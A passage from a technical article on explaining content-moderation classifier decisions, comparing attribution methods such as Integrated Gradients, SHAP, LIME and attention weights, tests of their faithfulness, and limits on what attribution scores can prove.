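In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The methods disagree because they answer different questions:

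| Method | Value at x = 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Would a tiny change in x change the score? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | How much would the score fall at x = 0 if the present slope held all the way? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | How much of the score's rise from the comparison input belongs to x? |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | How much does the score actually fall when x is set to 0? |

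With one feature, the last two must agree. With several, they can differ.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Four points in the example (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) have slopes of 1, 0, 0 and 0, if the corner at x = 1 counts as flat, and give an attribution of 0.5. Twenty points give 0.9, and 200 give 0.99. The engineer can detect such errors because the attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5%, and they advise adding points if it is further off. For a 40-word post, leave-one-out needs only 41 scores and may well take less computation. Integrated Gradients saves far more computation on images, where leave-one-out would need a score for every pixel.

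The invented comment shows how these methods relate to those in the previous section. Suppose an engineer could fade each word in gradually, with a, b and c running from 0 (masked) to 1 (present) for "migrants", "vermin" and "wrong". The simplest smooth formula that matches all eight scores in the table is

score = 0.05 + 0.15a + 0.35b + 0.35ab − 0.05ac − 0.05bc

The slopes at the complete comment are 0.45, 0.65 and −0.10, the same as the leave-one-out values. Averaging the slopes along the path gives the Shapley values, 0.30, 0.50 and −0.05. A real network might not follow this formula between the eight versions, so its results can differ.

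Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ. A system returns the lower of two signals, which have values of 1 and 3 and comparison values of 0. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole result to the first signal, while the Shapley value divides it equally between the two. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

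### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the score backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. The method needs only one backward pass.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give different results depending on how programmers wrote the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, using a rule that splits relevance equally between two multiplied quantities. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a comparison input of 0 gives each input 8 in both cases, and leave-one-out gives each 24. The difference in LRP's results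 cannot help explain why content was removed, because both versions of the calculation produce the same output.

You et al. also measured how closely several methods matched leave-one-out on BERT models that classify film reviews. On short reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 for a version of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as fixed, 0.22 for one that also passes relevance through those weights, and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, the figures were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. These low correlations don't prove that Integrated Gradients is wrong, because it compares the text with an input that has all content removed, while leave-one-out removes one token at a time. But an engineer who wants to know how masking a word would change the output is better off masking the word and measuring the change.

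### Why attention weights are a weak substitute

For each token, an attention head in BERT or a similar model gives every token in the text a weight and uses these weights to average the tokens' contents. The weights are easy to display as highlighting over a post, and they look like an explanation.

However, attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that "wrong" lowered the score. After the first layer, the position that began as "vermin" also holds information about neighbouring words, so a high weight there may not reflect the word itself. The standard BERT model has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights. The weights also don't show what the network does with the information it averages.

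Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions, using an older type of network with a single attention layer. On one set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores averaged about 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also change the weights drastically without changing the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered weights highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01.

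*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation and proposed tests for when attention can serve as one. In content moderation, the critics have the better case, because anyone who can read the attention weights can also compute gradients or mask words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes how developers can train a model to put little attention on chosen words while it still relies on them. A platform could therefore present attention maps in which the names of groups look unimportant even though they affect the score.

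Attention rollout is meant to improve on single attention maps by multiplying the weights through all the layers. In experiments by You and colleagues, its correlation with leave-one-out was only 0.08 on short reviews and 0.04 on long ones.

### From embeddings back to words

Gradients require inputs that can change by small amounts. Words cannot change this way, so gradients are computed for the numbers in each word's embedding. The standard BERT model uses 768 numbers per embedding, so "vermin" gets at least 768 attributions, which the engineer has to combine into one.

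Adding them up preserves the sign and, with Integrated Gradients, the correct total. This also makes it easy to combine the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. Another common choice is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which measures size but discards the sign, so "wrong" could look like a reason for the removal when it lowered the score.

The choice between the L2 norm and the mean affects results on real moderation data. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 attribution variants on hate speech classifiers. They checked whether high attributions for words such as "Muslim" identified the comments whose predictions changed most when they swapped in another group's name. The L2 norm did considerably better than the mean, probably because the mean depends on getting the direction of each word's effect right. The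 L2 norm is therefore useful for finding comments where a group's name affects the score, but it doesn't show whether the name raised or lowered it.

Another problem with Integrated Gradients is that its path passes through points that correspond to no word, such as the one halfway between a blank and "vermin". Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the comparison input for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that the all-zero embedding is not a valid input. But zeroed embeddings were among the poorer replacements in Hase and colleagues' tests, so the calculation is worth repeating with the mask token and with a neutral word. The user also cannot rely on the gradient to rephrase the comment, because the direction that lowers the score fastest may not lead to any actual word.

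### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on Civil Comments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a toxicity classifier. The classifier was RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, fine-tuned on 20,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 94%, but labelling every comment non-toxic would have scored 92%. Its F1 score for toxic comments was only 0.62, with 118 false positives and 120 false negatives.

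SHAP tended to concentrate attribution on a few explicit words, such as insults. In false positives, it sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in context. Integrated Gradients spread attribution across more words. In one comment that the classifier correctly classified as harmless, the words with the highest attributions were "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165). Dhara and Sheth conclude that Integrated Gradients captures more context but is harder for people to interpret.

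The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They used a small part of one dataset, selected the cases they discuss, and did not measure faithfulness. The detailed examples show SHAP on two comments and Integrated Gradients on a third, so readers cannot compare the methods word by word on the same text. Credit for "to" could reflect real use of context or come from the comparison input, which they do not specify. Masking "to" and rescoring the comment would have been an easy first check.

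### Posts that combine images and text

A meme can break a rule even when its caption and picture are each harmless alone. Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset deliberately includes such cases. The dataset's creators changed only the picture or only the text of hateful memes to produce harmless counterparts (*Hate-CLIPper*, 2022). *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that the best classifier that used only text or only images reached an average F1 of 0.53 on this dataset, compared with 0.80 for a model that used both.

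Separate shares for picture and caption can hide an interaction between them. Suppose a meme scores 0.90, and replacing the picture, the caption or both with neutral versions lowers the score to 0.10. A second meme also scores 0.90, and replacing both lowers its score to 0.10, but replacing only one lowers it to 0.50. The Shapley value gives picture and caption 0.40 each in both memes. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.80 in the first and 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0 in the second. A report on the first meme should attribute the high score to the combination of picture and caption. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates interactions between individual image patches and text tokens. It needs only scores for masked inputs, so people without access to the model's internals can use it too.

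Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, used gradients to find out whether a meme's text or image mattered more. They ran four versions of two image-and-text models, VilBERT and VisualBERT, on 500 memes. They scaled the gradients to make them comparable, then summed them separately for text and image. The sums averaged 3.0 to 3.2 for text and 4.1 to 7.7 for images, so they concluded that the image contributed more.

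That conclusion depends heavily on how the models divide their input. Hee and colleagues point out that each image supplied 100 regions, while the captions averaged 14 words. In the model with the largest gap, this works out to roughly 0.21 per word and 0.08 per region, which reverses the ranking. Gradients also measure sensitivity to small changes, so neither figure shows how much the picture or caption added to the score. Hee and colleagues' examples of errors are more informative. On the text of a harmless meme, Integrated Gradients gave high credit to "sandwich" and to "dishwasher", a word used in hateful memes as an insult for women.

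Captions are often part of the picture, which makes it harder to divide credit between image and text. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), an image-only version of the model CLIP did much better than a text-only version, probably because CLIP can read words in images. Removing the caption from the text input still leaves a copy in the picture, which the engineer also has to paint over. Videos contain even more repetition because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whole shots and the soundtrack make better features than single frames.

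### Attribution to internal concepts

The invented comment condemns an insult, but no single word expresses the condemnation. *xList-Hate* (2026) argues more generally that word attributions do not show how factors such as endorsement and dehumanisation combine into a decision. Recent work therefore attributes predictions to concepts, which are patterns inside the network that may correspond to such factors.

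Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, build the concepts into the classifier. Small modules attached to the layers of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, condense its internal representations into a limited set of concept values, and the final prediction uses only these values. On Civil Comments, the model's F1 was 0.708, slightly below the 0.716 of an ordinary version. On toxic comments that the model had correctly flagged, removing the concepts that most supported the prediction lowered the probability of toxicity by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when the same number of random concepts were removed.

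The first number shows that the model relies on those concepts, but removing random concepts is a weak comparison. Only about 22 concepts were clearly active in a typical comment, so a random selection consists mostly of nearly inactive ones. Removing other active concepts would be a harder test. The concepts also start without names. Ranjbar and colleagues collect the phrases that activate each one and have a language model suggest a name, but they warn that a name can sound convincing when the evidence for it is weak.

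Engineers can also use concepts to correct a fault. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a small set of multipliers that adjust each concept's influence. Before the adjustment, replacing one group's name with another shifted the log-odds by 0.45 on average. The adjustment reduced this shift to 0.24 and lowered F1 from 0.708 to 0.698.

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) extract concepts from an existing classifier. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the classifier's internal state as a combination of a few active concepts from a longer list. They tested it on seven language models and four datasets, including one of offensive tweets. Switching off an active concept changed the predicted label in 10% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. The range was 7% to 34% for HI-Concept, a competing method whose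 training specifically favors influential concepts. But the sentences that activated the same HI-Concept concept had less in common, so the most influential concepts are not always the easiest to understand.

When Le Bail and colleagues replaced the internal state with its reconstruction from concepts, the label stayed the same in 96% to 98% of cases. An engineer should check that the label also stays the same for a disputed post, because otherwise the concepts describe a different prediction. The engineer also has to find which words activated a concept, for example by masking words and recording the concept's value instead of the score.

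*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder's features directly as a toxicity detector. It selects features that are active much more often in toxic text than in clean text, and flags new text using a simple rule based on them. An engineer can trace every flag to a feature, a layer and a token position. But the method doesn't require anyone to interpret the features beforehand, so an engineer may trace a flag to a feature that nobody understands.

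Of these three methods, only the one by Le Bail and colleagues can help explain a past removal by an ordinary classifier, because a platform can train the autoencoder on that classifier after a dispute arises.

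## Testing whether an attribution is faithful and stable

An attribution is a claim about how a classifier behaves, so anyone who can query the classifier can test part of that claim. For a single disputed post, a tester with black-box access can do the following:

1. Replay the decision, and fix the output, the features and the comparison input before looking at any attribution.
2. Remove the features with the highest attributions and record the score, then keep only those features and record it again.
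3. Do the same with randomly chosen features, and with a different replacement for the removed words.
4. Recompute the attribution with new random samples, and on a few rewordings of the post.
5. Compute a second attribution with a method that works differently, and compare the two.

An engineer who can train models can also test the attribution method on a copy of the classifier whose decisions depend on known features, and check whether retraining would have changed the decision.

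### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures that most later work uses. If S is the set of features with the highest attributions, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only S)

High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is good too, despite the name, because it means that S alone nearly reproduces the score. The score table for the invented comment supplies both numbers:

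| Features in S | Score without S | Comprehensiveness | Score with only S | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vermin | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| migrants, vermin | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The 0.65 confirms that the score depended heavily on "vermin". The 0.40 shows that "vermin" is an incomplete explanation, since the word alone raises the score only halfway to 0.80 and leaves it below the threshold. Adding "migrants" completes the explanation. Without the two words, the comment scores the same as when it is fully masked, so "wrong" adds nothing by itself. The −0.10 means that the two words alone score higher than the whole comment, because "wrong" had been lowering the score.

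Negative sufficiency is common. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) interprets it as a model becoming more confident with less context to distract it. In the invented comment, however, the "distraction" is the condemnation that makes the comment acceptable.

The two numbers are more informative together. "Vermin" has high comprehensiveness and high sufficiency, which is typical of a word that needs another word to have its full effect. When a post contains two insults, each enough for a high score, both numbers are close to zero for either insult. A tester who computed only comprehensiveness would wrongly reject an attribution that named either insult.

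Neither number means much without a comparison. A word picked at random from the three would average 0.33 on comprehensiveness and 0.58 on sufficiency, so "vermin" does clearly better. DeYoung and colleagues also compare against random attributions, and on film reviews they found that removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. Every method has to remove the same number of words, because removing more usually lowers the score further. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In a 40-word post, the top 50% is 20 words, so for a single short post it seems more useful to report the results for one, two and five words separately.

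### Why these tests can mislead

Both tests use altered text that may be unlike what the classifier was trained on, and this is usually a bigger problem for sufficiency. Masking two words in a 40-word post leaves something close to a normal post, but keeping only two leaves 38 masks. A large gap in the sufficiency test might therefore mean that the two words were not enough, or that the classifier behaves erratically on heavily masked text.

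The tests also favor methods that remove words the same way the tests do. For a single word, comprehensiveness and leave-one-out both subtract the score without the word from the original score. So if the tester masks one word, no method can beat leave-one-out, whatever the classifier does. SHAP and LIME have a similar but smaller advantage over gradients and attention because they also use scores for texts with missing words. Good results from these methods are still informative, because the score did fall, but the comparison with gradients is not neutral.

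Changing the replacement makes the test less circular but can also change the result. The comprehensiveness of "migrants" is 0.45 when a mask replaces it and 0.06 when "people" does. An attribution that gives "migrants" a high value therefore passes the test with the mask and fails it with "people", so the tester has to specify which comparison the attribution was meant to describe.

Faithfulness scores can even depend on how words are removed. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared two versions of comprehensiveness on Portuguese comments about politicians. One version removes the top words outright, while the other perturbs every word in proportion to its weight. Scores on the two versions were almost unrelated. One model scored 0.218 on outright removal and 0.606 on the graded version, and another scored 0.454 and 0.430, so the choice of version determined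 which model's explanations seemed more faithful.

### Retraining, planted cues and random weights

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model on texts with gaps. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the top-ranked features from the training and test examples, train a new model on the remaining text, and measure how much accuracy it loses. If accuracy falls much further than after random deletions, the attribution method was finding informative words.

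ROAR can't show whether the attribution for a single disputed removal is faithful, though, because it tests a method over a whole dataset. The retrained model can also learn to use words that the original ignored, so accuracy may hold up even if the attributions were perfectly faithful to the original. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that people often need explanations for models they can't access, which rules out retraining.

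Planted cues give the tester a known answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took three real datasets, including one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and added artificial examples until each was 20% larger. Every artificial example contained special tokens that determined its label. They tried three kinds of cue:

- a single token that indicates the label
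- a token that indicates the label only if another special token is also present
- a pair of tokens whose order indicates the label

Before testing any attribution, the researchers checked that the models used the cue. Models trained on the mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of purely artificial test examples, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The first group had therefore learned the cue, and the cue was necessary for classifying these examples. A faithful attribution should rank the cue tokens highest. If a cue has two tokens and a method puts only one of them in its top two, its precision for that example is 0.5.

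Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple cues, while a method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT. Settings that papers often leave out, such as whether to explain the probability or the log-odds, could change a method's performance significantly. A platform could run this test on a copy of its own classifier, which seems a better way to choose an attribution method than relying on a published ranking from another model. But a method that can find a clear-cut cue like a planted token may still divide credit incorrectly among ordinary words that each matter a little.

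A quicker check is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random numbers and recompute the attribution. The classifier's scores are now meaningless, so the attribution should change completely. If "vermin" still stands out, the attribution reflects something other than what the classifier learned, such as the word's position or rarity. Passing this check is only weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because it can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

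*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) fine-tunes a model on data in which neither particular words nor their positions predict the label. If an attribution method still consistently assigns higher scores to certain words or positions, the bias probably comes from the method rather than the model.

### Human highlights and what they measure

Many papers on hate speech evaluate attributions against words that people highlighted. The usual source is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three paid annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. These highlights are called rationales. On average, annotators highlighted about 5.5 of a post's 23 tokens.

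Agreement with the annotators' highlights measures plausibility but cannot establish faithfulness, because the annotators were explaining their own judgement and had no information about any classifier. When a classifier makes a mistake for a bad reason, a faithful attribution should differ from the highlights, since nobody would highlight the words that caused the mistake.

The results show that an explanation's overlap with the highlights and its faithfulness can diverge, even within a single model. Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network on both the labels and the highlights, then explained its predictions with its attention weights and with LIME. They measured overlap with a token-level F1 score, and faithfulness by removing each method's top five tokens.

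| Explanation of the same network | Overlap with human highlights | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.506 | 0.281 |
| LIME | 0.407 | 0.343 |

Attention matched the human highlights more closely than LIME did, but the words LIME picked mattered more to the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues had found the same pattern on film reviews, where attention had lower comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the words it picked reduced the model's confidence in its prediction by less. An appeals reviewer who judged the explanations by eye would probably have preferred attention in both cases.

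Training can widen this gap, because a developer can train a model to place its attention weights on the words people highlighted. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* does this with a penalty for mismatches. As the penalty grew, the score for overlap with the highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572. At the paper's chosen setting, comprehensiveness was 0.417, below the 0.500 that Mathew and colleagues measured for LIME on a BERT model also trained on highlights. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different models. The rise in overlap is evidence that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the attention weights reveal why the model made a decision.

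Human highlights are also an uncertain standard for plausibility. Muscato and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 on the HateXplain highlights, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any two annotators' highlights shared only about a third of their combined tokens. HateXplain also has a gap that matters for appeals, because it has no reference explanation for harmless posts that a classifier wrongly flags, such as the invented comment. Annotators highlighted nothing in posts that most of them considered normal.

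*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares three hate speech models by how well their attributions match human highlights. Integrated Gradients and SHAP rank the models in the same order, which suggests the ranking doesn't depend on the attribution method. But the model whose attributions best match human highlights under both methods may not have the most faithful attributions under either.

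### The misogyny benchmark

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT models on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets. They explained individual predictions with gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sampling-And-Occlusion (SOC), which masks a word while varying the words around it. To test faithfulness, they erased one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted probability of misogyny.

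The English model wrongly classified "You are a smart woman" as misogynous:

| Word | Change in probability when erased | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | +0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | +0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

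Only erasing "woman" changes the classifier's output much, and SHAP and SOC both single out that word. The gradient gives "smart" almost as much credit as "woman". Integrated Gradients gives "woman" a negative value, which would mean the word made the classifier less likely to label the text misogynous. Based on examples like this, Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and SOC for misogyny classifiers and advise against gradients and attention.

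The recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the word "benchmark" suggests. It consists of worked examples instead of average scores, and the researchers judged plausibility by their own expectations. Their faithfulness test is leave-one-out, which favours SHAP and SOC for the reasons given above. It also assumes that each word acts independently, which is false in one of their Italian examples. The text is a two-word curse followed by a crude remark about a woman, and the classifier gave it a probability of only 0.03. Erasing the first word of the curse raised the probability by 0.947, and erasing the second raised it by 0.797. SHAP gave the first word a score of −0.69 and the second −0.01.

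SHAP gave the second word a value of −0.01, which badly understates its effect as measured by erasing one word at a time. However, −0.01 could be the correct Shapley value, which is an average over combinations of the other words. The second word is an insult to women when it stands alone, so it may raise the probability in some combinations and lower it in others, averaging close to zero. Erasing single words cannot distinguish this from an error in SHAP.

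Attanasio and colleagues also ran a check that other testers could copy. After the attributions suggested that one vulgar word was a source of errors, they looked at all the test tweets containing it. The classifier wrongly flagged 93% of the harmless tweets with that word, compared with 49% of harmless tweets overall. This comparison uses many posts to support a suspicion that began with a few attributions, and it doesn't depend on how testers erase words.

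### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work on hate speech also finds attention a poor guide, but disagrees about Integrated Gradients. Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, fine-tuned four models on film reviews and on 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% were hate speech. For every model on both datasets, removing SHAP's top words lowered confidence more than removing the words with the most attention. SHAP and attention also agreed less with each other when the researchers compared across the two kinds of text. A ranking of methods based on film reviews, which are about ten times as long as the tweets, may therefore not hold for short posts.

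In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), by contrast, Integrated Gradients did best. Removing the words it selected lowered confidence by 0.72 to 0.74 on HateXplain and by 0.82 on a dataset of bullying posts that mix languages. These very large drops are hard to reconcile with the misogyny benchmark or with the near-zero correlations that You and colleagues found between Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out.

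The treatment of signs may be part of the explanation. The 2026 paper converts each attribution into a probability distribution over words, which has no negative numbers. If that conversion uses the size of each value, Integrated Gradients would do well even on "You are a smart woman". Its two largest values, ignoring signs, belong to "smart" and "woman", and removing both words would probably lower the classifier's probability sharply. The method would then identify words that matter but get the direction of their effect wrong. That would still be a serious failure for a user who wants to know whether "wrong" counted in their favour.

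The number of words removed is another possibility. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which uses the same two datasets, describes selecting either a fixed number of top words or every word above a cutoff. With a cutoff, a method that spreads credit over many words can have more words removed and so produce a larger drop.

Wang and colleagues compared attribution methods by swapping group names, in what is probably the largest comparison on this task. Leave-one-out was among the best methods for finding biased predictions by BERT. Methods that appeared more faithful on standard tests were not necessarily better at finding bias, which is a good reason to test an attribution on the question it is meant to answer. If an auditor suspects that a group's name raised the score, swapping the name is a more relevant test than deleting the top five words.

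### Repeated runs and small rewordings

LIME and most estimates of Shapley values depend on random samples, so a tester should run them about ten times and report the average and the spread. The tester should not rank words whose averages are too close to tell apart. Gradients and attention weights are normally the same on every run, but that doesn't show that they are faithful.

Small rewordings are harder to interpret, because both the attribution and the classifier's behavior may change. Attanasio and colleagues tested "Ann is in the kitchen", which their English model classified as misogynous with a probability of 0.53. Replacing "Ann" with "David" lowered the probability to 0.14 and SHAP's value for "kitchen" from 0.27 to 0.09. Erasing "kitchen" lowered the probability by 0.243 in the first sentence but by only 0.067 in the second, so the drop in SHAP's value reflected the word's smaller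 effect on the classifier rather than instability in SHAP.

The tester should therefore rescore the reworded post and repeat the removal test on it before drawing any conclusion. The invented comment could be reworded as "It is wrong to call migrants vermin." If the attribution for "vermin" changes a lot but the measured effect of removing the word stays the same, the attribution method is unstable. If both change together, the classifier is sensitive to phrasing, which is worth reporting in itself.

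### Equally accurate models that decide differently

An attribution can be perfectly faithful to a classifier that could easily have turned out differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same toxicity model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 models that were about as accurate as a popular public version. They repeated the experiment with a second model and dataset, keeping 16 of 20, and then ran all these models on four collections of toxic and harmless texts.

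| | First model (35 versions) | Second model (16 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

People quote the 34% figure, but it counts a text as contested even if only one of the 35 versions gives a different decision, and adding versions can only raise it. The 8.3% figure is a better estimate of how often replacing one version with another would change the decision. On contested texts, about 14% of the versions were in the minority on average, or roughly five of the 35. Gomez and colleagues compare such decisions to a judge flipping a coin, but the versions usually split far from evenly.

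Several of the collections were designed to challenge classifiers, and the public version was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four. Versions might disagree less on ordinary posts, but the conflicts were not confined to borderline cases, since versions also disagreed about texts on which every human annotator agreed. With the first model, texts attacking LGBTQ people were contested more often (around 35%) than misogynist and misandrist texts (around 30%).

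Suppose a platform retrains its classifier with ten different seeds, and only six of the resulting versions remove the invented comment. The attribution for the deployed version would still correctly show how "vermin" and "migrants" raised its score to 0.80, but a full explanation of the removal would also include the seed, which no attribution can contain. Outsiders cannot discover this by querying the deployed model, because the conflict appears only when someone compares several versions. The platform could train a few more versions to check for it, then recompute the attribution on each one to see whether the same words matter in all of them.

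Attributions are less useful than direct tests for choosing the least biased of several models. Wang and colleagues tried to make this choice by comparing how much credit attribution methods gave to the names of groups in each model's decisions. No method consistently did as well as swapping the names in a few hundred validation examples and measuring how much the model's output changed.

### When attribution methods disagree

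Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools, and 21 had often seen this happen. The interviewees cared whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. All but one said that the sizes of the attributions were not comparable across methods, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

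Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures of agreement. One is the share of top features that two methods have in common. Others also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign. Comparing only the sizes of attributions is a poor test. In the invented comment, leave-one-out gives "vermin" 0.65, LIME 0.53 and the Shapley value 0.50, yet all three rank the words in the same order with the same signs.

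For the input "You are a smart woman", the gradient and Integrated Gradients both rank "woman" and "smart" as the top two words, so they agree completely on which features matter most. But they put the two words in opposite orders and disagree on the sign of each, so their agreement on rank and on sign is zero. Reporting only the overlap of top features would hide these differences.

Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

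Choosing the explanation that looks most sensible selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Taking a majority vote is not much better, because several methods may share a flaw. For example, LIME and SHAP both rely on texts with missing words, so both can go wrong if the classifier handles such texts badly. Developers can also adjust how much explanation methods agree by making agreement part of a model's training, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). That may be useful, but it means that agreement doesn't show that either explanation is faithful.

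When attributions conflict, a tester should first check whether the methods measured the same thing. One may have explained the log-odds and the other the score, or one may have compared the post with a masked version and the other with a version that used neutral words. If so, both can be right, and the tester should report what each one measured. If the conflict remains, querying the classifier directly can often settle the part that matters. For "You are a smart woman", the most useful finding to report is that erasing "woman" lowers the probability by 0.476. SHAP and SOC are consistent with this finding, but the tester should also report that Integrated Gradients gave the word the opposite sign, so that readers don't think all the methods agreed.

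For the invented comment, a report could read: "Masking either 'vermin' or 'migrants' reverses the removal. Three methods rank 'vermin' above 'migrants'. Replacing 'migrants' with 'people' lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.74, and the comment is still removed." It should also give the number of runs, the spread of their results, the results for random words, and every method the tester tried, including any whose results did not fit. If no query can settle the order of two words, the report should name both without ranking them.

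## What an attribution score does and does not prove

An attribution can pass all these tests and still not support the conclusion that someone draws from it. Suppose a platform disables an account, and the account's posting rate has an attribution of −0.6. The attribution may contain no information about inputs the classifier was never given, so it may not show whether posting more would have lowered the score further.

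### How two classifiers can share an attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score of the comparison inputs. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

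With only one feature, completeness settles the answer, because that feature gets the whole gap:

attribution = f(x) − average of f over the comparison inputs

Suppose a classifier's log-odds are f(x) = x² − x, where x is an account's posting rate, scaled so that the average is 0. The disputed account has x = 1, so its log-odds are 0. Of ten comparison accounts, three have x = −1, four have x = 0 and three have x = 1. The classifier returns 2 for the first three and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.6. The attribution to posting rate is the disputed account's log-odds minus this average, or 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. But the slope of f is 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1, so posting slightly more would raise the log-odds.

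The −0.6 is correct as a comparison, since the account scores 0.6 below the average. The whole difference comes from the three accounts at x = −1, and the classifier's response to values just above 1 does not affect it. A second classifier, g(x) = 0.75 − 0.5x − 0.25x², also returns 0 for the disputed account and averages 0.6 over the ten accounts, so its attribution is also −0.6, but its slope at x = 1 is −1. Someone who knows only the score and the attribution cannot tell f from g, so they cannot tell whether posting more would raise or lower the score.

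The general proof uses the same freedom. It requires a class of models that can combine any behaviour near the disputed input with any scores further away, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. Given two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, one can adjust their distant scores until the attributions match. With several features, one can build each model as a sum of functions, one per feature, and linearity allows the same adjustment for each feature separately.

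Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. An analyst has a rule that uses only the attributions to decide between two hypotheses, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the score" and "a small increase lowers it". The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering "raises" for the least favourable model in which that is true. Its specificity is the corresponding probability for "lowers". An analyst who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1.

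No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more than that. If a rule outputs "raises" with probability p for f, it must do the same for g, because their attributions are identical. It is then right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so it cannot be right more than half the time for both. The same argument applies to other questions about behaviour near the input, such as whether the model responds to a feature at all.

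### The experiments and the direct remedy

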